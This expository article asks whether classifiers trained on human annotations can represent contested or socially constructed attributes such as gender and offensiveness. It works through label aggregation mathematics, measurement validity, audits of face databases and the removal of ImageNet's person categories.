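# Can classifiers trained on human labels represent socially constructed and contested attributes?

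## From human labels to a trained classifier

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns to sort or score new cases from examples that already have answers, called labels. An email may be labeled "spam", a photograph "cat", and a comment under a news article "offensive". Training fits a mathematical function to many pairs of examples and labels. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns categories, or probabilities of categories, to new inputs. Classifiers filter mail, sort medical images, moderate online discussion and estimate the gender or mood of people in photographs.

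The labels usually come from people. This causes little trouble for cats, since anyone who doubts a label can look at the animal. For gender, race, emotion and offensiveness, the right label depends at least partly on social practice, and people who know the subject well disagree about it. Critics conclude that a classifier trained on such labels learns only the labellers' opinions. Defenders answer that human judgement is a good guide to some of these attributes and the only possible guide to others, such as offensiveness, which they argue can only be what people find offensive. The dispute is partly about how training works and partly about what kind of attribute is being classified.

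### The steps of supervised learning

A company that wants to detect offensive comments might collect tens of thousands of comments and write a labelling scheme, which lists the permitted labels and explains how to apply them. The scheme might allow only "offensive" and "not offensive", define "offensive" in two sentences and give a few examples. Annotators then label the comments. They are often crowdworkers, whom the company hires by the task through an online platform. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, point out that such platforms often treat workers as interchangeable, although a worker's background can affect the label.

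Annotators disagree, so the company asks several people about each comment and combines their labels into one, usually by majority vote. Developers treat the resulting labels as correct and call them the ground truth, though the phrase suggests a fact that anyone could check. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that ground truth is essentially a human consensus, and that it often reflects definitions handed down to the annotators by developers and domain experts.

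The company sets some of the comments aside and trains the model on the rest. During training, the model produces an output for each comment, and a program compares the output with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The company then runs the model on the held-out comments and counts how often the output matches the label. However, the held-out labels come from the same scheme and the same sort of annotators as the training labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, a paper posted in 2011, contains an early warning that when one mechanism labels all the data, the test set has the same systematic errors as the training set, and high accuracy may only mean that the model has fitted those errors well.

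### What cross-entropy training converges on

The usual measure of discrepancy for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "offensive" for some comment. If the comment's label is "offensive", the loss is −log p; if the label is "not offensive", it is −log(1 − p). A confident wrong answer therefore costs a great deal. Now suppose that, among all the annotators whom the company might have asked, a share η (eta) would call this comment offensive. The average loss for the comment is

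L(p) = −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p).

Its slope is −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = η. The second derivative is positive, so the loss has its only minimum there, where the model's output equals the split among the annotators. With η = 0.4 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.4, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.984 at p = 0.1. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) goes through this derivation and extends it to any number of categories. There the average loss is the entropy of the label distribution, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's distribution equals that of the labels.

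The proof in *Dynamics to decision* (2026) makes explicit that an exact match requires training to reach the best possible loss over the whole population of inputs and the model to be capable of expressing the true function. Real training only approaches this ideal. A given comment usually appears once in the data, with one label or a handful, so the model has to estimate the split in labels from similar comments. The target is still the distribution of labels given the input, and a comment's offensiveness enters the calculation only through its label.

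### A worked example

Suppose 80% of annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. If 30% of group A and 80% of group B call a post offensive, the overall share of annotators who call it offensive is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40.

If the company collects one label per post from a randomly chosen annotator, the model's output for posts like this one tends to 0.40. If it instead collects five labels and keeps the majority verdict, the output tends to the probability that at least three of the five annotators say "offensive", which is about 0.32 by the binomial formula. With panels of twenty-five, the figure is about 0.15. The table also shows what would happen if the company recruited annotators from only one group.

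| Annotators drawn from | Single labels | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Group A only | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Group B only | 0.80 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

The annotators' opinions are the same across the top row, but the aggregation differs, and it makes a 40% minority look like 15% uncertainty. A company that applies a cut-off at 0.5 may never notice, because it gets "not offensive" in every cell of that row. Scoring the model against majority labels will not reveal the problem either. Over many posts like this one, a model that always outputs "not offensive" agrees with the majority of twenty-five about 85% of the time, but it agrees with individual members of group A 70% of the time and with members of group B 20% of the time. Group B's view is in the raw data, but majority voting removes it from both the training labels and the test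 labels. Denton and colleagues give this loss of minority perspectives as a reason to publish individual labels alongside the aggregated ones. Developers can also train on soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote, or model each annotator separately.

Aggregating labels can still be useful, though. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which m annotators label each example, and compares training on all the labels with training on the majority vote. When the trained model correctly describes how annotators produce labels, using all the labels is better. It needs less data and yields calibrated probabilities (when the output is 0.4, the label is "offensive" in 40% of cases), while majority-vote training makes models overconfident, increasingly so as m grows. On two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, majority-vote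 training gave worse calibration and more classification errors. But when the trained model misdescribes the labelling process, as models usually do, majority-vote training still benefits from extra annotators, and training on all the labels loses most of its advantage.

These results assume that all of Cheng and colleagues' annotators share one underlying rule for separating the two categories and differ only in how noisily they apply it. Nobody has shown that groups A and B in the example share a rule. If they don't, a larger panel brings the label closer to the majority's opinion, but not necessarily closer to the truth. For a company that only wants to know how a panel of twenty-five would vote, 0.15 is the correct answer.

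### Independent mistakes and shared assumptions

The case for majority voting is clearest when labelling errors are accidental. Suppose every annotator would, on reflection, call a comment offensive, but each presses the wrong button one time in ten, independently of the others. The majority label from five annotators is then wrong less than 1% of the time. Even without voting, a model trained on many single labels tends towards a predicted probability of 0.90 that such comments are offensive. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies them correctly even though a tenth of their training labels were wrong.

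Mistakes of this kind therefore average out in the model's yes-or-no decisions, provided they are rare and balanced enough to keep the predicted probability on the correct side of the cut-off. The probabilities themselves are less robust. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) includes a proof that even purely random labelling errors bias them unless the errors cancel exactly, which is unlikely. The 0.90 is an example of this bias, because the share would have been 1 without slips.

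Errors from shared assumptions do not average out. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate this with height. The average of repeated measurements converges on a person's true height if the ruler is accurate, but on a wrong value if the ruler is biased. Annotation instructions can introduce the same kind of bias. If they tell everyone to mark any comment containing a certain word as offensive, adding annotators will not correct the labels, and the model will confidently reproduce the rule. The same happens without instructions when all annotators share an assumption. Such errors are also easier for a model to learn than random ones. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that the resistance of pre-trained language models to artificial label noise does not carry over to real human mistakes, because these correlate with the wording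 of the text and so give the model a pattern to learn.

The layout of an annotation form can change the labels it collects. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 annotators in the United States to label a set of 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned them to one of five screen layouts. The definitions of hate speech and offensive language were identical throughout, but the two questions appeared on one screen, on successive screens in either order, or in two separate rounds. With both questions on one screen, 51.6% of labels were "offensive", compared with 59.0% when annotators judged all their tweets for offensiveness before starting on hate speech. Hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts. Classifiers trained on labels from different layouts also made different predictions for the same unseen tweets. However, they did no better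 on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so the layouts had not produced five separate notions of offensiveness. Still, a difference of about seven percentage points from layout alone is large enough to matter to anyone who reports how common offensive tweets are.

Researchers increasingly replace human annotators with large language models, but this does not remove the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs, three times each. Repeating a run with the same model and design gave nearly the same labels (a median agreement of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Changing the design lowered the median to 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending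 on the model and design. High repeatability therefore does not show which of these figures, if any, measures hate speech.

Annotators disagree for more reasons than slips and biased instructions. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish four sources of disagreement: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits (such as strictness or lack of expertise), momentary lapses, and real differences in interpretation, where careful people hold different views of the correct label. They tested the scheme on 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Two months later the same annotators reviewed the labels and the written reasons for them, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, errors varied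 far more between items than between annotators. When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, the variation between items almost disappeared, and most of the variation was between annotators. Four annotators are too few for firm conclusions, and sentence logic is not a social attribute. Even so, whether a disagreement seems to come from a hard item or from a difference between people depends on whose judgment the analyst uses as the standard.

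### Socially constructed and contested attributes

There are reasons to expect disagreement about some attributes however carefully they are labelled. A socially constructed attribute exists, or has the boundaries it has, because of social practices and norms. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking took the core of this claim to be that nature did not make the thing, or its present form, inevitable. Hacking also stressed that people, unlike atoms, react to being classified. They may adopt a label, resist it or change how they live because of it, and over time the category stops covering the same people in the same way. Smart and colleagues draw on this idea when they describe annotation as automated social categorisation that risks fixing in place categories that keep changing.

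Sally Haslanger, another philosopher, distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that social forces cause something to exist, as when customer demand leads a plant breeder to create a new rose. The second is that social relations are part of what it is to belong to a kind. Being a landlord is constructed in this second, stronger sense because it consists in a legal relation to a tenant, which no examination of the landlord's body would reveal. Haslanger argued that gender and race are also constructed in this sense, as social positions that people assign based on real or imagined bodily features. Other philosophers reject that account, and their disagreement introduces the other notion, contestedness.

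An attribute is contested when informed people disagree about its correct definition. W. B. Gallie introduced the phrase "essentially contested concepts" in 1956 for concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with each side having reasons and knowing that the others have theirs. The problem of labels arises whenever people currently dispute the definition, whether or not the dispute could ever end.

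Socially constructed attributes are not always contested. Who holds a driving licence is entirely a matter of social construction, but hardly anybody disputes what holding one means. Labels that have nothing to do with sorting people into kinds can also be contested. For example, Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found competing definitions of coreference, the relation between expressions such as "Robert" and "he" that refer to the same person.

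"Socially constructed" and "contested" are often confused with "vague", "subjective" and "unreal". Vagueness concerns borderline cases. Two people may fully agree on what "tall" means and still hesitate over a man of 178 centimetres, whereas a dispute over whether offensiveness depends on the speaker's intention or the hearer's reaction also affects cases that are far from borderline. An attribute is subjective if it depends on the response of the individual who judges, as with whether coffee tastes good. Being a landlord is not subjective, because a tenant cannot end the relation by feeling differently about it. Social construction does not make a thing unreal either. Money and marriage are products of social practice, and they have causes and effects like anything else. So calling an attribute socially constructed does not by itself show that a classifier cannot detect it, since a program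 could identify landlords very well by searching a land register.

### Constructs, definitions and validity

Jacobs and Wallach brought the social sciences' vocabulary for measuring unobservable attributes to the study of classifiers. A construct is the attribute to be measured, such as socioeconomic status or the quality of a teacher. An operationalisation is the procedure used to measure it. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the result as a measure of the construct. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The construct was a patient's need for care, and the operationalisation was the predicted cost of that care. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so the software could have predicted costs perfectly and still failed to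 measure need. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

A developer can go wrong in defining a concept or in measuring it, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. The background concept is the broad collection of meanings that people associate with a word. Somebody has to narrow it to one explicit definition, the systematised concept, before anyone can build instruments to measure it, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and aggregation rules. In the paper's example, the background concept is text that demeans social groups. A team might narrow it to particular groups and linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and then have annotators count the patterns. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational". More careful counting would not answer that objection,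 because it concerns the definition.

Many developers seem not to define the attribute they ask annotators to label. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests for language models, more than half of which relied on a contested definition or on none. Without a definition, annotators have to supply their own, and these may conflict. Wallach and colleagues observe that two well-known tests for stereotypes left it unclear whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

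Jacobs and Wallach propose seven kinds of evidence for assessing validity, which raise roughly these questions when applied to offensive comments. Face validity is whether the results look plausible. Content validity is whether the procedure covers everything in the stated definition, and whether that definition is itself disputed. Convergent validity is whether the scores agree with those of other, already validated measures, and discriminant validity is whether they differ from measures of something else, such as mere swearing. Predictive validity is whether the scores predict related events, such as complaints from readers, and hypothesis validity is whether they support what researchers already know about offensive speech. Consequential validity concerns what happens to people when somebody uses the scores. Accuracy on held-out labels addresses few of these questions. It shows how well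 a classifier agrees with its annotators, but the validity of their labels needs separate evidence.

### What a classifier might represent

The claim that a classifier "represents" gender or offensiveness can mean at least four things, and much of the dispute comes from people switching between these meanings.

Saying that a classifier represents a socially constructed or contested attribute may mean that it reproduces the judgements its annotators made under a particular labelling scheme. Held-out labels are the proper test of that. A more ambitious claim is that the classifier captures how people in general, or in some country, would judge the same photograph or comment. This requires the annotators to resemble the population in question, and a high score against their own labels is no evidence that they do.

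For attributes of people, the standard may instead be the person's own description or legal status. Nearly all observers may see a man in a photograph of someone who is a woman by her own account, by her passport, or both. Testing a classifier against this standard requires asking the person or checking the document. Whether the classifier's output deserves authority over that person, even when it is accurate, is a separate question of legitimacy. Finally, the claim may concern the disputed concept itself, such as what gender really is or which comments really are offensive. No dataset of correct answers exists for that, so someone has to defend a definition by argument and then show that the classifier's outputs are a valid measure of what it defines.

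A classifier can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a report of 95% accuracy is incomplete without the standard used to measure it.

### The sceptical argument

The case against such classifiers can now be put in the form of premises and a conclusion.

1. A model trained on labels learns, at best, the distribution of labels given the input.
2. The labels record judgements that people made under a labelling scheme.
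3. For socially constructed and contested attributes, such judgements are not the attribute.
4. Therefore the model does not represent the attribute.

The mathematics of cross-entropy supports the first premise. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* makes the same point in statistical notation. Ideally, one would learn the distribution of the true value given the input, but the true value is unobserved, so one has to settle for the distribution of the recorded label. A model may have other knowledge from earlier training on text or images, but training on the labels still pulls its outputs toward those labels. The second premise roughly describes how annotation works, though it has to be read more loosely when labels come from official records, from the people they describe, or from a language model.

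The third premise is much less secure. To support the conclusion, it has to mean that annotators' judgements neither make up the attribute nor track it well enough to measure it. It isn't enough that the judgements are distinct from the attribute, since a thermometer reading is distinct from the temperature and still represents it. Both parts of the premise can be challenged. Some attributes may consist, wholly or partly, in how people judge. Perceived gender is by definition the gender that observers ascribe, and on some views a remark is offensive because a certain community takes it to be, though it then matters a great deal whether the annotators belong to that community. Other attributes don't consist in anyone's judgement, but observers may still detect them reliably, or reliably for most people and badly for a few. Which of these holds for gender, race, emotion or offensiveness depends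 on the attribute and the set of labels, and the third premise is the one the cases test.

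## How image datasets define gender and other kinds of people

The label "female" on a photograph in a training set may come from the person herself, from an official record, or from a stranger who glanced at her face. For many of the datasets that researchers used in the 2010s, the source of the label is not clear from the documentation.

### The documentation of 92 face databases

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the databases behind facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular individual, and facial classification, which assigns a face to a category such as "female". To find databases that researchers actually use, they collected 16,505 unique papers in December 2019 from the digital libraries of the ACM, a computing association, and the IEEE, an engineering association. They kept the 277 papers that dated from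 2014 to 2019 and had author-supplied keywords such as "face recognition". These papers mentioned 160 databases. They selected the databases of still images, dropped those without people and two without documentation, and merged most multiple versions of the same database, which left 92.

Three of the researchers then coded the papers, websites and other documents that accompany each database. They recorded whether these mentioned gender or race, and whether every image had a label or the creators gave only a summary such as "56% female". They also recorded whether the creators named a source for their categories and, if they labelled each image, whether they explained how they assigned the labels. The standard was lenient, since a claim to relevant expertise counted as a source, as did a citation. The coders discussed their decisions as they went, and the lead author checked the final codes.

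Of the 92 databases, 34 had no information about gender or race, and 25 had only summary demographics. Among those 25, only VGGFace2 gave a source for its categories, the online knowledge base Freebase. The remaining 33 had a gender label for every image, and 15 of them also had a race label.

| What the creators provided | Gender labels (33 databases) | Race labels (15 databases) |
|---|---|---|
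| Source for the categories and description of annotation | 2 | 3 |
| Description of annotation only | 2 | 3 |
| Source only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 29 | 9 |

The gender figures may slightly undercount the databases that come with a description of how gender was labeled. Scheuerman and colleagues also report that twelve crowdworkers annotated each of 2,222 faces in 10k US Adult Faces for gender, race and other attributes, and they mention a database of Indian film actors with gender labels taken from a film website. Counting both as descriptions would still leave 27 of the 33 databases without one.

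Labels may be correct even when the creators of a database don't explain how they assigned them. Some creators photographed volunteers in a studio and may have asked them their gender and race, but later users cannot find out. The same creators often described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length, which suggests that they thought gender and race too obvious to need explaining. Yet the racial categories differed from one database to the next. All but one of the labelled databases recorded gender as "male" and "female" or an equivalent pair. In the exception, the creators marked 5% of faces "unsure".

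### How the creators explained their labels

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits for testing gender classifiers, is among the best documented of the 92 databases. Its creators assigned gender from each politician's name, title and appearance. They said they used two categories because existing benchmarks and classifiers did. The new database therefore took its categories from older ones, most of which gave no source for them.

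IBM's Diversity in Faces used both an automatic estimator and crowdworkers to label gender. Its creators reported the estimate as a score between 0 and 1 instead of "male" or "female", and they warned that oversimplifying gender could produce technology that does not "work fairly for all of us". The score can indicate uncertainty about which of two categories a face belongs to, but it has no value for a person who belongs to neither.

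In PubFig, a database of public figures, the only gendered labels were "male" and "attractive woman". The creators kept a label only when three crowdworkers agreed on it, and they collected more than 125,000 labels this way. Requiring agreement could not correct the decision to ask about attractiveness only for women.

In MORPH, a dataset of photographs from public records, 33 people had a recorded race that differed between images. The dataset's creators settled some cases by the majority of the images and others by team consensus. They marked the rest "Other", noting that it was "difficult to guess their race from the photos". Many other teams presumably made similar guesses without documenting them.

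Only the documentation for the HRT Transgender Face Database discussed transgender people. It defined a transgender person as someone who changes gender through hormone replacement therapy, again without citing a source, and treated the change as a difficulty for recognition software. This definition leaves out transgender people who do not take hormones.

### From dictionary nouns to labels on photographs

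The creators of face databases usually start with faces and then add labels, but ImageNet, the dataset that did most to advance image recognition in the 2010s, began with a list of words. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate most of the roughly 80,000 noun entries in WordNet. This dictionary-like database groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. The researchers wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures of each concept, to help software search and organise images and recognise objects in them.

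They sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines, and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten results was right, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a definition, a Wikipedia link and a set of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained what the definition described.

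The number of votes a picture needed depended on the concept. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a first sample, and a program used their votes to estimate how reliable a given split of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against gave a confidence of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. Independent checkers examined 80 of the categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled.

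The 80 categories sampled to check the accuracy of ImageNet's labels in 2009 were all mammals or vehicles, and that version of the dataset had no branch for people. The ImageNet team later extended its labeling procedure to the rest of WordNet, including its nouns for kinds of people. The full dataset grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 categories of people.

For categories of people, workers could only accept or reject a picture for the noun they were given. They could not propose a better word or object that the category made no sense for photographs. A worker checking for Burmese cats can compare the animal with a description of the breed, but a worker checking for debtors can rely only on an idea of what debtors look like.

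As a safeguard, the procedure left a concept empty if no picture of it won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that pictures could not easily illustrate the concept. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a later study by members of the ImageNet team, explains why this did not keep unsuitable nouns out. With so many candidates, a few pictures were likely to pass. People also tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a certain thing. And search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, even when most of the people it describes do not look distinctive.

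### Excavating AI and the repair of ImageNet

In 2019 the technology scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen brought these categories to wide attention in *Excavating AI*. They found a woman in a bikini under "slattern", a man drinking beer under "alcoholic" and a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser". "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

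Crawford and Paglen argue that assumptions enter a dataset at every level, from the hierarchy of categories to the individual picture. The hierarchy placed "hermaphrodite" below "bisexual", which was below "sensualist". Categories such as "snob" and "debtor" imply that such people have a look in common. A picture of a young woman on a beach towel was labeled "kleptomaniac", and moving it to a better category would correct that label but leave the category in place for somebody else. Crawford and Paglen conclude that training data cannot be built from a neutral standpoint, and that deleting offensive words or balancing demographics does not easily solve the problem.

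To show people the effects of ImageNet's person categories, Crawford and Paglen made ImageNet Roulette, a website with a model trained only on those categories. It found the face in an uploaded photograph and returned a label. The site fairly demonstrated what the categories produce, but it did not show that ordinary products were labelling people as kleptomaniacs. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of these were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Crawford and Paglen's general conclusion is also broader than their examples support. "Loser" is insulting and nothing in a photograph could establish it, but neither objection applies to "scuba diver".

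By then, ImageNet's own team was trying to draw such distinctions among its labels for people. Yang and colleagues had begun in autumn 2018, and ImageNet had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Twelve graduate students from four countries went through the 2,832 labels without considering the pictures. They marked slurs and profanities as offensive. They marked a label as sensitive if it could offend when misapplied, which included labels for ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation. They were to exclude a label if they could think of any reason against it.

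The students judged 1,593 labels unsafe, more than half of the total. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these were classed as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive, and that Crawford and Paglen would take ImageNet Roulette offline because it had "achieved its aims". Some of the remaining 1,239 labels were still gendered. The instructions gave "Woman" and "Transgender" as examples of sensitive labels, but the students judged "daughter", "sister", "mother" and "bridegroom" safe.

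Yang and colleagues stress that a "safe" label is only one that does not offend. To assess separately whether people can tell from a photograph that a label applies, they used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind.

Crowdworkers rated how easy each of the 1,239 labels was to imagine, from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"). The researchers mixed in twenty labels with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "irreligionist", and discarded all ratings from workers who got these badly wrong. They collected ratings for each label until three in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average so far, which took a mean of 8.8 ratings. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The median was 2.60, and only 158 labels reached 4, the minimum that Yang and colleagues recommended for training. Fewer than 6% of the original person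 categories survived both steps. In its final update, ImageNet (2021) removed 2,702 categories, slightly more than the study had proposed, and left the 1,000 competition categories unchanged.

### Attributes that a photograph does not show

Imageability concerns a limit that better annotation cannot remove. A classifier that uses only photographs must give the same output for two people whose pictures look the same, even if only one is a philanthropist. The highest accuracy any classifier can reach is the probability of the most likely attribute value given the picture, averaged over all pictures. If 5% of the people in a collection are philanthropists and nothing visible distinguishes them, the most accurate classifier labels nobody a philanthropist, so it is right 95% of the time but its output gives no information about who is one.

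Agreement among annotators does not raise this limit. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". A photograph usually does not show whether someone comes from the Bahamas, but a search engine returns people in traditional costume. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 photographs of Bahamians show such a costume, and only those 50 reach the annotators. The annotators all say "yes", the model learns to recognise the costume, and it scores almost perfectly on held-out pictures from the same search. But it identifies only one in twenty photographs of Bahamians in general, and it also labels a tourist wearing the costume as Bahamian.

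A test by Yang and colleagues suggests that this problem arises in practice. They trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, using 700 pictures of each, and tested it on 200 more of each. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories with an imageability of at least 4, and 53.0% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The classifier therefore did well on many labels that people found hard to picture, and imageability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories. High accuracy can come from features of the pictures that have little to do with the label. For example, "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, had an imageability of 2.5 but an accuracy of 89%, because many of its pictures showed ancient artefacts, which look nothing like the people in other categories.

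The cut-off at 4 removes many unsuitable labels, but a high rating does not prove that a label suits photographs. "Daughter" received a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing visible separates a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters who have a daughter can easily picture her, which does not mean they can pick out daughters in photographs. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the construct was whether a picture can show the attribute, but the operationalisation measured how easily a word brings an image to mind. Raters also gave low scores to unfamiliar words, such as "cotter", a Scottish peasant.

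Gender shows why an attribute must be defined before anyone can judge whether it is imageable. Perceived gender is imageable almost by definition, since it is what observers see in the picture, but a person's sense of being a man, a woman or another gender may not be visible. To find out who appeared in ImageNet's remaining person categories, Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers label perceived gender as "Male", "Female" or "Unsure". They meant "Unsure" to cover both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression. It was most common in "birth" (58.2%), which mainly showed newborn babies, and "scuba diver" (16.5%), where people wore masks and wetsuits. Because "Unsure" combined two different things and mostly recorded hidden faces and bodies, it could not be used to count people outside the two main categories.

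### From the labelling scheme to the prediction

The labelling scheme fixes what a standard classifier can output before training starts. For K permitted labels, the model computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, for each picture. It converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The model's probabilities for its labels always add up to 1. If the only labels are "male" and "female", with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. For a photograph of a non-binary person, the model also divides the probability between "male" and "female". More photographs of non-binary people would not change this if annotators had to choose between the same two labels, because the model computes no score for a category that is not on the list and so can never predict it.

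By contrast, every category on the list receives some probability for every picture, because the exponential function is never zero. It may still never be the top answer. If "kleptomaniac" made up 1% of the labels for every type of picture, a well-trained model would give it about 1% each time and never rank it first. But ImageNet's pictures came from separate searches for each category. Any feature that a category's pictures happened to share, such as a pose or a beach towel, became evidence for the label, and a new person with the same features would receive it. In practice, a category with enough distinctive pictures will be the model's top answer for at least one person.

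Developers can add an "unclear" label or have the model give no answer when its highest probability is low. Both options help when a face is hidden or blurred, but not when a person's category is missing from the labels, since the model may assign a high probability to the wrong category.

Many newer models have no fixed list of categories. One of them, CLIP, scores how well a picture matches any piece of text, so the user supplies the categories. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, gave CLIP sixteen descriptions related to gender, including neutral ones. It chose a neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she", and it often misjudged people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". The longer list of categories did not stop CLIP from relying on associations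 in its training data.

### Dataset documentation since 2020

Some of the most criticised datasets are no longer in use. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its creators had also gathered by searching for WordNet's nouns, went out of use after an audit described in Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021). Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets used to test for unfairness and found that the creators of seven had withdrawn them, usually without saying why. Only four of the 27 included any mention of consent from the people shown.

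FHIBE, the dataset by Xiang and colleagues, addresses much of what Scheuerman and colleagues had asked for, and Scheuerman is one of its authors. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people reported their own pronouns, in six categories, and their own ancestry, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time. Each annotation includes an anonymous code for the annotator, along with the annotator's age, pronouns and ancestry if disclosed. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because they considered gender identity more sensitive and less public. A "she" label in FHIBE therefore means that the person reported using that pronoun, but it does not state their gender identity.

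The FHIBE team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, kept about a third of them, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and software. FHIBE is a dataset for testing models, and Xiang and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale needed for training.

Large collections are moving from human annotators to models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in a huge set of pictures from the web. Three models that handle both images and text sorted a sample of three million cropped images of people into "female", "male", "mixed" (for several people) and "unclear". The researchers then trained a classifier on 100,000 of these images, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and ran it on the whole collection.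 The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples, but those came from the same selection of easy cases. On two existing datasets it was 95% and 90% accurate. Two people also checked 648 pictures, and the classifier never labelled someone "male" whom they had labelled "female", or the reverse. Where it disagreed with them, it had sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was out of sight.

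Girrbach and colleagues describe each of these steps, state that their labels record perceptions and not identities, and release the labels only on request. Their documentation is excellent by the standards of the 2020 audit, but their scheme is still a gender binary with two extra labels for pictures that don't fit.

The same is true of *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets in which three non-experts decided each person's gender by majority vote. The paper acknowledges the limits of a binary scheme and explains that transgender and bi-gender people were poorly represented in its data. But annotators cannot tell from photographs alone how many transgender people a dataset includes, so this explanation assumes something the method could not establish.

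Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how well language research documents its annotation. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model's agreement with the final human coding was 0.606, about the same as the 0.585 between individual human coders. Reporting improved over the period. Papers now often state how researchers recruited annotators and how much they annotated, but still tend to omit the annotators' demographics, training, pay and level of agreement. These are studies of text, so the figures may not apply to face databases.

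### Coarse categories for narrow purposes

Two gender categories may describe gender poorly but still be good enough for some purposes and not others. Most creators of the 92 databases declared one of three purposes.

Many databases were made for recognising individuals, which requires names or numbers but not gender labels, so their creators usually left gender out. Without those labels, however, nobody can check whether the software fails more often for women.

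The defence is most convincing for databases meant to reveal such failures. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark was built to compare how often commercial products misjudged men and women, and those products gave only two answers. Girrbach and colleagues studied how models acquire stereotypes from pictures and captions. They found that a simple linear formula, using how often men and women appear with certain words in the data, predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Perceived gender is arguably the right attribute for that purpose, since the models also learn from appearances, and occasional mistakes about individuals matter little in totals over millions of people. Even so, a test with two categories cannot detect failures that affect people outside them, so a product could misjudge every non-binary person and still get a perfect score.

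Classifiers output the labels used in their training databases. Binary gender labels in these databases are defensible only if everyone understands the output as perceived gender, but 29 of the 33 labelled databases gave neither a source nor a description of annotation to make that clear.

ImageNet's person categories fail for a different reason. They were meant to help software find and recognise things in pictures, but they were too fine-grained for that. They included different ranks of professor, which can't be told apart in a picture. The three kinds of people in the competition subset worked much better for this purpose.

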